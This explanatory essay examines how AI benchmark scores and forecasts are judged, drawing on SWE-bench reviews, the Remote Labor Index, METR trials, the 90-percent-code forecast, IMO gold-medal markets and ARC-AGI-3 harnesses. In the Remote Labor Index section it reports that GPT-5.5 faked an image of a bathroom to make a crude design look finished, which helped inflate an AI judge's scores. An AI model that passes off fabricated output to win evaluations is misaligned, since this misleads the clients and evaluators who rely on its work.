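Many questions use a benchmark score to indicate what AI can do in real work. The best evidence on whether that is justified comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source projects. A model gets the project's code and the issue, and its fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests.

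For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved 68 percent of them, so METR treats a 68 percent approval rate as a perfect score. Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On the adjusted scale, the automated scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' approval rates.

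Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR leaves open whether the models could have written acceptable fixes, since each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. METR also thinks better prompts could resolve many of the problems. But the study does show that a score of 60 percent on this benchmark didn't mean a project could use 60 percent of the fixes as submitted.

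The Remote Labor Index is closer to paid work. It consists of 240 projects from 23 freelance fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project takes about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

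When the index came out, the best agent had a rate of 2.5 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the increase may come from better elicitation, since the newer models also had stronger scaffolds. They could work for up to 24 hours with professional software, and a second agent criticized each result until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

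The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent, more than double the rates from human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the crudeness of the real design was visible only in the accompanying 3D model. A question asking whether either model would automate 15 percent of the projects would have resolved Yes with the AI judge and No with the human evaluators.

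Even a high rate wouldn't show that AI could replace a freelancer. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index to come with real usefulness, but note that its tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks like these, where success is easy to check, and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

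Measuring whether AI makes people faster is a further step away from benchmarks. METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on major open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), although the developers had expected AI to save them time. The best models at the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

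METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time the original developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38 percent less to 9 percent more for the original developers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones.

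METR considers even these estimates unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably discouraged others. The missing developers and tasks were likely the ones for which AI helped most, so METR believes the true speedup was probably larger. This makes it hard to resolve questions about use with controlled trials, because the more people rely on a technology, the fewer are willing to work without it.

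### What adoption figures count

Surveys of use are also ambiguous. In August 2026, Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* cited PwC's latest global workforce survey, in which 14 percent of respondents used generative AI daily and 6 percent used AI agents. These figures count people, so they are weak evidence of how much of the work AI does. Someone who has a chatbot polish one email a day counts as a daily user, as does someone who hands over most of their job.

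Figures for software measure output instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub in mid-2026, or 4.5 percent of all public commits there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That implies about 58 million public commits a week, while GitHub was handling 275 million public and private commits combined. If the difference is private code, the 4.5 percent figure leaves out nearly four-fifths of the commits on the site, as well as everything written with other companies' tools. A question about AI's share of "all code" needs a source that covers much more than this, and it isn't clear that one exists.

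### The forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code

Amodei's most quoted forecast, from the interview of March 10, 2025, is an example of one that leaves out these details. He said "we are not far from the world" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code," and added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI was writing "essentially all of the code." He said programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions and judge whether the design was secure.

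The deadline for the 90 percent forecast therefore fell between June 10 and September 10, 2025. The second forecast, for March 2026, used only the word "may." Three days after the interview, Fore (2025) dropped that word in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, telling readers that AI would be doing all new coding within months.

Amodei was forecasting use, since his claim was about what AI "is writing." But its wording left open whose code he meant and whether a script that someone runs once and throws away counts the same as a line in a finished product. It also didn't include a source for the figure.

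Several graders took "the code" to mean everyone's code, and on that reading the forecast clearly failed. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* found after six months that the industry was nowhere near 90 percent. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) still listed it as missed in August 2026.

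The most thorough grading is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which appeared a little over seven months after the interview. It gave Amodei the benefit of the doubt by counting only Anthropic's code. It estimated that AI wrote about 50 percent of the lines that Anthropic merged, meaning added to its shared code, though a minority of teams had reached 90 percent. AI's share of all code that was at all useful, including scripts run only once, was probably closer to 90 than to 50 percent. Redwood Research thought most people would have had merged lines in mind, so it ruled that the forecast hadn't come true. The estimate relied partly on private conversations with employees because Anthropic hadn't published a precise figure.

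Amodei disagreed, at least at first. In a later interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true on many teams, but not uniformly. News articles reported the stronger claim.

To score the forecast, Redwood Research also had to turn it into a probability. It read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, and so roughly a 65 percent chance of success within six months. It guessed that its own forecast would have beaten this one by a little over one bit, meaning that it would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened.

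Later evidence was more favorable to Amodei's forecast. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that the head of Claude Code hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. In March, a year after the interview, Daring Fireball revisited the forecast in *Claim Chowder* (2026), expecting to find it laughable, but concluded that although it was too simple, AI may well be writing 90 percent of lines of code.

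In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. According to a footnote, the company's leaders had estimated 90 percent or more by including scripts and experimental code. The footnote also describes the 80 percent figure as conservative, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. The Next Web used 80 percent in its headline about the report, while The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

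| Whose code | What counts | Ruling for September 10, 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | All new code | No | No complete count; Claude Code made 4.5% of public GitHub commits in mid-2026 |
| Anthropic's | Merged lines | No; about 50% a month or so later | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic's | All useful code, including one-off scripts | Unclear | 90% or more by June 2026, by its leaders' estimate |
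| Some Anthropic teams' | Merged lines | Probably yes | Some engineers reported 100% by January 2026 |

The fairest ruling is No. Judging the forecast by merged lines at Anthropic is already generous, and AI's share of those lines was far below 90 percent at the deadline. But the forecast was much closer to being right about the direction of events than a No suggests, since AI's share rose from almost nothing to more than four-fifths in about 15 months.

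The forecast attracted so much attention because people expected a high share of AI-written code to transform software development, but that share is a poor indicator of such a change. Suppose a programmer writes 100 useful lines a day and then has an AI add 900 lines of throwaway scripts. AI now writes 90 percent of the programmer's code, although the useful output has barely changed. Redwood Research guessed that even a true 90 percent share would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

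By September 2026, according to Narayanan, AI was writing nearly all of the code at many companies and teams. They still needed software engineers, however, and were releasing software only moderately faster, and it was unclear whether users were much better off. Someone who had used the forecast to plan for the end of programming jobs would have been badly misled, even if it had come true on time.

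A question about who directs the work might have served that reader better. Anthropic began publishing a measure of this in September 2026, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. The August share was more than 90 percent if it includes work on which Claude only collaborated under close direction. A question asking whether AI does most of Anthropic's research would therefore resolve No if it counted only work that Claude led, and Yes if it also counted collaboration.

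## One mathematics result and the different verdicts it received

Amodei's forecast about code was hard to grade because he didn't specify what would count. The writers of questions about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, mostly did specify this, but their criteria differed. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had reached the contest's gold-medal score. Several prediction markets had asked, in similar words, whether this would happen by the end of the year. Some resolved Yes and at least one resolved No.

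On each of two days, IMO contestants get 4.5 hours to solve three problems. They write full proofs, and graders score each from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. The score needed for gold changes from year to year because gold goes to roughly the top 8 percent of contestants. According to Epoch AI (2025), four complete solutions were enough for gold in three of the previous ten contests, and the other seven required five.

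### The forecasts of Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known of these questions came out of a November 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI. Christiano at first thought an AI gold medal was well over five years away, then raised his probability after looking at some problems and medal thresholds. In February 2022 he published his final figures for the contests through 2025, giving an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was a market based on this disagreement, and would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

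Both forecasts referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, a public challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Yudkowsky then noticed that its rules required the AI to be open source, and public before the first day of the contest. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a forecast come out false "even where the technical capability exists." He restated his forecast as a more than 16 percent chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, whether or not the AI's owner released it.

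Yudkowsky's new wording created another difficulty because it could cover a system finished in December, months after the problems and their solutions had gone online. Christiano had in mind a system built before the contest. Christiano said he would have given about 10 percent, instead of 8, if companies had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

One trader on Manifold raised the risk that a company would release a model in October that had somehow seen the problems, even though its training data supposedly ended in May. The same trader pointed out that the market leaned toward Yes because only one of the two men had to agree. Others argued about whether a good result by o3, a new OpenAI model, on the 2024 problems would count. Christiano settled that by replying there that he would judge only by the 2025 contest. Yudkowsky, asked there how likely he was to rule on edge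 cases, said he expected that he and Christiano would work out how the debate had been settled and write it up.

### What the two companies announced

In 2024, two specialized Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems. The price of Yes on the Manifold market then rose as high as 85 percent, but it fell during 2025 and was at 45 percent shortly before that year's contest. One reason for doubt was a study in which leading language models scored under 5 percent on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a similar contest that requires full written proofs.

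The 2025 contest took place on July 15 and 16. On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, the gold threshold. Google DeepMind announced the same score on July 21 for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think. Both systems worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limits. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

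The evidence for Google's result was stronger. Google DeepMind (2025) had official IMO coordinators grade its proofs by the same criteria as the students' work. OpenAI hadn't entered the contest. It recruited three former IMO medalists, who graded each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. In the discussion thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter objected that OpenAI had in effect awarded the medal to itself. Another summarized the mathematician Terence Tao as demanding that anyone comparing AI with human contestants disclose their methods in advance.

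Neither model was available to the public. OpenAI said it didn't plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. The market on the bet still jumped to 93 percent after OpenAI's announcement and resolved Yes once Christiano confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky gained one bit over Christiano because he had given an AI gold about twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 0.13 bits (log₂(0.92/0.84)), because both men had expected no gold. Christiano thought part of his error had little to do with AI, because he had overestimated how hard the problems were. He had corrected much of that within a week, before seeing any new AI progress.

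### Christiano's rules

Before the contest, Christiano published the rules he would use to concede or claim victory. They work as a checklist for judging a result that a company reports about its own system.

**The system had to be finalized before the contest.** Its software had to be written, its computers built, and its settings chosen. Otherwise engineers could adjust the system until it solved these particular problems, or its training data could include published solutions. Outsiders can rarely check this, so Christiano gave companies the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest and showed no clear sign of adjusting the system after a failure. OpenAI announced its result three days after the second session, and Google five days after.

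**The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems.** Without this limit, a program could search for days, as Google's had in 2024. If a company reported times only for the problems its system solved, Christiano would assume that the system had divided the remaining time equally among the others. For example, if it solved problem 4 almost instantly, it would have had 2.25 hours for each of the other two, so a solution to problem 5 would count if it took two hours but not if it took three. If a company wouldn't give any times and its system seemed to need a great deal of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the limit. He set no limit on cost.

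A system could write many proofs for each problem, but it had to choose one itself to submit as its final proof. This prevents a person who knows the answer from picking out the one good proof.

The rules barred a company from building a hundred systems, or running one system a hundred times for 4.5 hours each, and announcing whichever run won gold. A company could divide its computers among a hundred approaches if an automatic procedure chose between them. The ban on picking the best run applied only within a company. If a hundred companies each made one attempt, any success would count, so the question could still resolve Yes by luck. Luck isn't a convincing explanation for the 2025 results, because two companies independently got full marks on the same five problems.

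Christiano followed the Grand Challenge in counting only complete solutions. A human contestant can reach 35 points with four complete proofs and seven points from partial solutions to the other two problems, but a system's partial solutions would earn nothing. Christiano added that he didn't want to quibble over whether a proof deserved six points or seven.

AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, so in 2024 people had to translate the problems for it. Christiano allowed this if the translation would give a human contestant no meaningful help. If a problem asked for a number or a formula, the system, not the translator, had to find it. The manual translation was one of two possible grounds for disqualifying the 2024 result on a related Manifold question, *Will an AI get bronze or silver on any International Math Olympiad*. In 2025 both systems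 read the official problem statements, so the issue didn't come up.

Christiano expected companies to grade their own work and would accept any conclusion that looked defensible. If there was serious doubt and no defensible claim to gold, he would resolve the question to his own probability that the proofs would have earned full credit on enough problems. To estimate this, he would imagine a capable team leader arguing for the proofs before the IMO's jury, as leaders do for human contestants, but he would be pessimistic about proofs too long for any person to have written.

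The weakest part of this list is trusting companies to grade themselves, as OpenAI did. The ruling didn't depend on OpenAI's result, though, because official graders gave Google's system the same score. Outsiders still had to take both companies' word that nobody had adjusted the systems after seeing the problems.

### Markets that named an outside prize

Polymarket and Kalshi had real-money contracts on the same contest. Under its opening terms, the Polymarket contract (as reproduced by the data site Struct) resolves Yes if any AI gets an IMO gold medal by December 31, 2025. Under the terms that follow, Yes requires either the IMO Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize (a competition for AI mathematicians) to show that an AI has won its challenge or prize. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* is about whether an AI has won the gold medal before January 1, 2026. Its outcome is based on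 information from the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets, the trading firm behind the AIMO Prize.

Neither contract named the IMO or the companies that ran the systems as a source. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so they hadn't met the Grand Challenge's open-source rule. This was the obstacle Yudkowsky had complained about more than three years earlier. In the last trades on Polymarket, Yes cost 0.1 cents and No cost 99.9 cents, although two AI systems had by then reached the gold-medal score.

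| Question | What had to happen | Who or what decided | Price of Yes before the contest | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the bet | An AI built before the contest is able to get gold | Christiano or Yudkowsky | 45% | Yes |
| Manifold, on public models | People outside the lab can get gold-medal solutions from an AI that was accessible before the contest | The question's author | — | No, on July 29, 2025 |
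| Polymarket | An AI gets a gold medal by the end of 2025 | IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize | — | Apparently No, from the final prices |
| Kalshi | An AI has won the gold medal before 2026 | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets | 30% | Unconfirmed; the named sources point to No |

Manifold also lists a separate sweepstakes version of the question on the bet, with the same title and text, in which people traded a currency called Sweepcash for the chance to win cash prizes. That version was marked N/A on December 9, but the original play-money market resolved Yes.

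Some traders understood the difference between the contracts in advance. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* had its own rules, which required, among other things, that reliable publications report the result by August 20. When one trader on Manifold pointed out that real-money markets were at 30 percent and Manifold was at 70, another suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. A trader could have bought Yes on Manifold and No on Polymarket and won both bets.

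The source a question named mattered more than how loosely the question was worded. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only that an AI "win Gold" in a given contest before the end of 2025, wording about as vague as Polymarket's opening sentence. It didn't name a prize, and its author resolved the mathematics option Yes. Question writers who care about the score should ask about it explicitly, because none of these questions had a clear answer when read literally. The IMO gives its medals to students, and no AI received one.

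### A public model inside a scaffold

The question on public models led to the sharpest dispute. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) asked whether, once the problems were online, at least some members of the public could use an AI model to produce solutions that would win gold. People outside the model's developer had to be able to use it before the contest. This excluded both winning models, so the answer depended on what older models could do.

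MathArena, a project that tests AI on new mathematics contests, had tried several models. For each answer, a model wrote 32 solutions and picked the best by judging them in a knockout tournament. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 31.6 percent of the points, or about 13 out of 42. The question's author called this a fair evaluation and ruled No on July 29.

A trader had already objected, citing a paper that claimed gold-level work from the same Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a scaffold in which the model wrote a solution, then reviewed and improved it. A separate prompt told the model to grade the proof strictly and list every error and gap. The model then revised the proof and graded it again. The scaffold accepted a proof only if it passed grading five times.

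Part of the gain came from letting the model reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens at a time, and it almost always ran out on the first draft. Each further step gave it a new allowance. Huang and Yang reported that with this help the model solved five of the six problems.

In the first two versions of the paper, however, the prompt for problem 1 included a hint to use mathematical induction, and the prompt for problem 2 included a hint to use analytic geometry, which turns a figure into coordinates and equations. Huang and Yang argued that these were standard methods that a larger automated system would have tried anyway, so the hints only saved computing time.

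The Manifold question's creator didn't accept this. He pointed out that they "literally gave the model hints" and had sampled one solution 20 times. He added, half-jokingly, that putting the solution in the prompt and asking the model to repeat it would work on all six problems. He argued that once solutions are public, researchers who know them can steer a model toward them, even without meaning to.

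The hint for problem 2 probably helped Gemini little, because language models tend to solve geometry problems with coordinates anyway. The hint to use induction on problem 1 was more substantial, because induction is the central step in the standard solution and none of the public models that MathArena tested had solved that problem. Google had also put general tips on IMO problems in its own model's instructions, but tips written before the contest, unlike these hints, can't depend on the actual problems.

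Huang and Yang then removed the hints. The third version of their paper, dated July 31, two days after the market had closed, contains new solutions to both problems. They used the same code and model but needed more attempts. In the fourth version, the scaffold also solved the same five problems with two other models, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The paper reports an accuracy of about 85.7 percent for each model, although five full solutions out of six is 83.3 percent.

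This answers the complaint about hints, but not the author's wider concern. The solutions had been online for two weeks by then, and the researchers could see which attempts were going well. They say they ran the procedure "some number of times," and they hadn't measured how often the automatic grader accepts a wrong proof. Christiano would also have had reasons to reject the result. The hint-free solutions came more than a week after the contest, and the paper gives no running times to compare with the 4.5-hour limit.

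Ruling No was reasonable on the evidence available on July 29, and it fitted the author's stated aim of keeping information about the contest from reaching the model. But the question as written was about what members of the public would be able to do, with no limit on time or attempts, and the third version supports a fair case for Yes on that reading. The trader who raised the paper had also asked for more time, because other people might find clever ways to prompt the older models, and the question did not require a ruling that week.

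The best way to settle the argument is to run the unchanged scaffold on problems that nobody had seen when it was written. MathArena did this with the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang published their code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7 percent alone and 94.5 percent with the scaffold, which would have placed it 92nd and third, respectively, among 434 human participants.

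Results on harder problems were much weaker. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a paper from the developers of Gemini Deep Think, reports expert grades for proofs on a set of advanced IMO-style problems.

| System | All advanced problems | Newly written problems only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's scaffold | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (public version) | 37.6% | 31.7% |
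| Gemini Deep Think (gold-medal version) | 65.7% | 61.1% |

On the newly written problems, where the model couldn't have seen a solution, the scaffold added less than two percentage points. Together, the two tests suggest that the scaffold helps a lot with problems the model can nearly solve and hardly at all with harder ones. A public model may have been able to solve the five easier problems of 2025 and still have been far behind the systems OpenAI and Google had announced.

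The Manifold question's creator proposed a similar test of his ruling. He promised to admit his error and pay everyone who had bet on Yes twice what they would have won if someone found a prompting strategy that won gold on the 2025 problems with a model from early 2025, and exactly the same strategy then won gold or nearly so at the 2026 contest. A newer model's gold medal in 2026 wouldn't count, because the test requires running an early 2025 model on the 2026 problems with the strategy unchanged.

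### How much the medal showed

Three weeks after the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little about progress in AI capabilities because the problems had an unusual spread of difficulty. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates IMO problems on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal." He rated the five problems that the AI systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed at 50.

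AI had already solved harder problems than those five. Google reported in May 2025 that Deep Think had solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. The contest therefore couldn't show whether the new systems had surpassed their predecessors. Solving a problem rated 35 or 45 would have been informative, but the contest didn't include one.

Epoch AI also found the proofs familiar. Problem 3 was the hardest one solved, but a contestant can solve it by repeatedly substituting obvious values into the condition it states. In problem 1, a person can see at a glance that removing a line along one side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind. Google's and OpenAI's models used paragraphs of algebra to prove this. Problem 6 needed real creativity, and neither model found the right answer.

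Epoch AI had warned before the contest that medals are an unreliable measure, because the threshold depends on human scores and different problems are hard for AI than for people. One of its own forecasts relied on a proxy that failed. It gave a 5 percent chance that a language model would produce either a creative solution or any solution to problem 3 or 6, which are normally the hardest. This happened when both companies' models solved problem 3, but only because that problem was unusually easy that year.

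Christiano's 4 percent forecast about the hardest problem was better protected because it took the problems' subjects into account. It normally referred to problem 6, but it switched to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, which he thought was especially hard for AI. The second exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6 by working through a long series of cases but failed problem 3. In 2025 the forecast referred to problem 6 again, and both systems failed it. The gold-medal market alone would not have shown this limit on what the systems could do.

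Some people disputed that the medal was old news. In the discussion of OpenAI's announcement, a commenter called the result obvious to anyone paying attention. Another replied that the market had been at about 40 percent just beforehand, so plenty of people who were paying attention had doubted it. The result also mattered because general language models had achieved it, while the 2024 systems were specialized. Epoch AI itself had said in advance that a gold medal for a language model would show improvement at writing proofs.

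Epoch AI did see an advance in reliability. Each model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were complete. Even a system with a 95 percent chance on each problem would complete all five only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Such reliability is hard to achieve with proofs in ordinary language, because no program can check them.

Later tests were more informative than the contest. The gold-medal version of Deep Think scored almost twice as high as the public version on the newly written problems in Google's benchmark, so it seems to have been a substantial improvement. Epoch AI also tried the public version ten times on each of two hard problems from the 2024 IMO, and it failed every time. If it had at least a 25 percent chance of solving a given problem on each attempt, the probability of ten failures in a row would be less than 6 percent.

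By January 2026, AI was also contributing to research mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and how another AI system, Aristotle, converted the proofs into Lean so that a computer could check them. Most of the problems were easy by research standards. One of them, problem 397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for its IMO team. Others, such as problem 728, had been open, but they were minor and could be solved with known methods.

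## Running a fair test of a capability

The dispute over public models at the Olympiad arose partly because researchers built their scaffold after the problems were online. Anyone able to run a new test can prevent most such disputes by following these steps in order. The organizer first writes down which system will take the test and under what rules, chooses unpublished tasks, and sets a budget. The next step is *elicitation*, getting the system to show its best performance, which must be done on separate practice tasks. The organizer then freezes the set-up, runs the scored attempts, gives the results to graders who don't know which system produced them, and publishes the records.

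### One model, two scores

The set-up needs this much care because it can determine the result. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one set-up and 70.3 percent with another, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a colored grid. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal, so it has to discover them by making moves. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the human baseline number of moves for a level by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25 percent of the credit. An unfinished level earns nothing. A model could therefore score 70 percent by finishing every level with about 20 percent more moves than people, or by playing most levels well and failing the rest.

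ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, calls a scaffold a *harness*. In its standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses memory features from the model's developer. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, these features preserve the private reasoning of OpenAI's models between moves and summarize the history when it gets long.

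OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why these features matter. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared too. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

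| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The adapted score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. A question about which company has the best model on ARC-AGI-3 would resolve to OpenAI on the adapted set-up and to Anthropic on the standard one.

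ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard set-up compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with its developer's memory features. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, objects to scaffolds built for it or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

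By that standard, a question about whether an AI system *can* play these games should use the adapted score. OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products and didn't design them for this test. But a question that asks only whether a model "scores 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3" has two defensible answers for GPT-6.2 Astra.

It is easy to mistakenly compare scores from tests run under different conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasted a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra with one of 62.7 percent. The first run also used "high" reasoning and the second "max." With both on "low," the scores were 98.0 and 17.5 percent. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent beat Anthropic's Opus 5 at 30.2 percent, but OpenAI had used the public games, and ARC Prize takes its official scores from harder private games.

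The set-up sometimes matters more than the model, but not always. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites METR's 2024 experiments as evidence that, on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made much more difference than changing the model version. The results on ARC-AGI-3 are more mixed. On the standard set-up, OpenAI's score rose by about 55 points, from 7.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Switching GPT-6 Astra to the adapted set-up added another 36 points.

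### Fixing the system, the tasks and the budget

Suppose the university from the COBOL example is preparing its test of ten programs. It has to name the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the scaffold and the tools. It has to decide in advance what happens if a machine crashes, and who may stop a run and for what reasons. An organizer who halts bad runs early and restarts them is in effect picking the best attempt. If the developer wants to keep the scaffold secret, the university can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the code before the test. Anyone who later sees the code can check that nobody changed it.

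The tasks have to be new to the system and to the people who prepare it. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public demonstration games and two private sets of 55 each. ARC Prize uses one private set to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the developers' servers. It shares the other with very few partners. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives overfitting and contamination as the reasons for reporting top scores only on held-back tasks. ARC Prize also released a program that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score proves.

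A budget can limit money, time, attempts or actions. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize stops a model once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. This barely lowers the score of a model that needs more actions, because finishing the level right at the limit would earn only 4 percent of the credit.

A model's reasoning setting is a poor substitute for a budget, because a run with more reasoning can cost less. On the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra's run with the most reasoning was its cheapest, at about $26,000, while its run with reasoning turned off cost almost $50,000. The COBOL question avoids this problem by allowing $100,000 and 14 days for each program. It should also set a limit on the developer's spending on preparation, because a month of practice could otherwise cost far more than the test.

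### Eliciting the best performance on practice tasks

A tester who tunes a system on the scored tasks can't tell whether the system has improved or the set-up now fits those tasks. To measure the difference, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, had AI models write their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3, try them on five games and revise them twice. They repeated this 27 times and tested every version on twenty other games not used in the revisions.

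The practice games and the other games started with similar average scores, about 26 and 25 percent. Average scores then rose by 8.42 points on the practice games and 2.80 points on the others (95 percent interval −1.44 to 7.35), so reporting only the practice results would have made the gain look three times as large.

The models never went back to an earlier version, even when a revision had made the results worse. Choosing the version with the best practice score would have raised the gain on the other games to 4.53 points. The university could choose a scaffold the same way, by giving the developer three extra COBOL programs for practice and freezing whichever version does best on them. The developer shouldn't see the other ten programs.

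**Prompting** takes the least work of these methods, since it changes only the instructions. A model that succeeds with a plain request almost certainly had the ability already, but one that fails might still succeed with a better prompt. A prompt can also contain part of the answer, as the hints for the Olympiad problems did.

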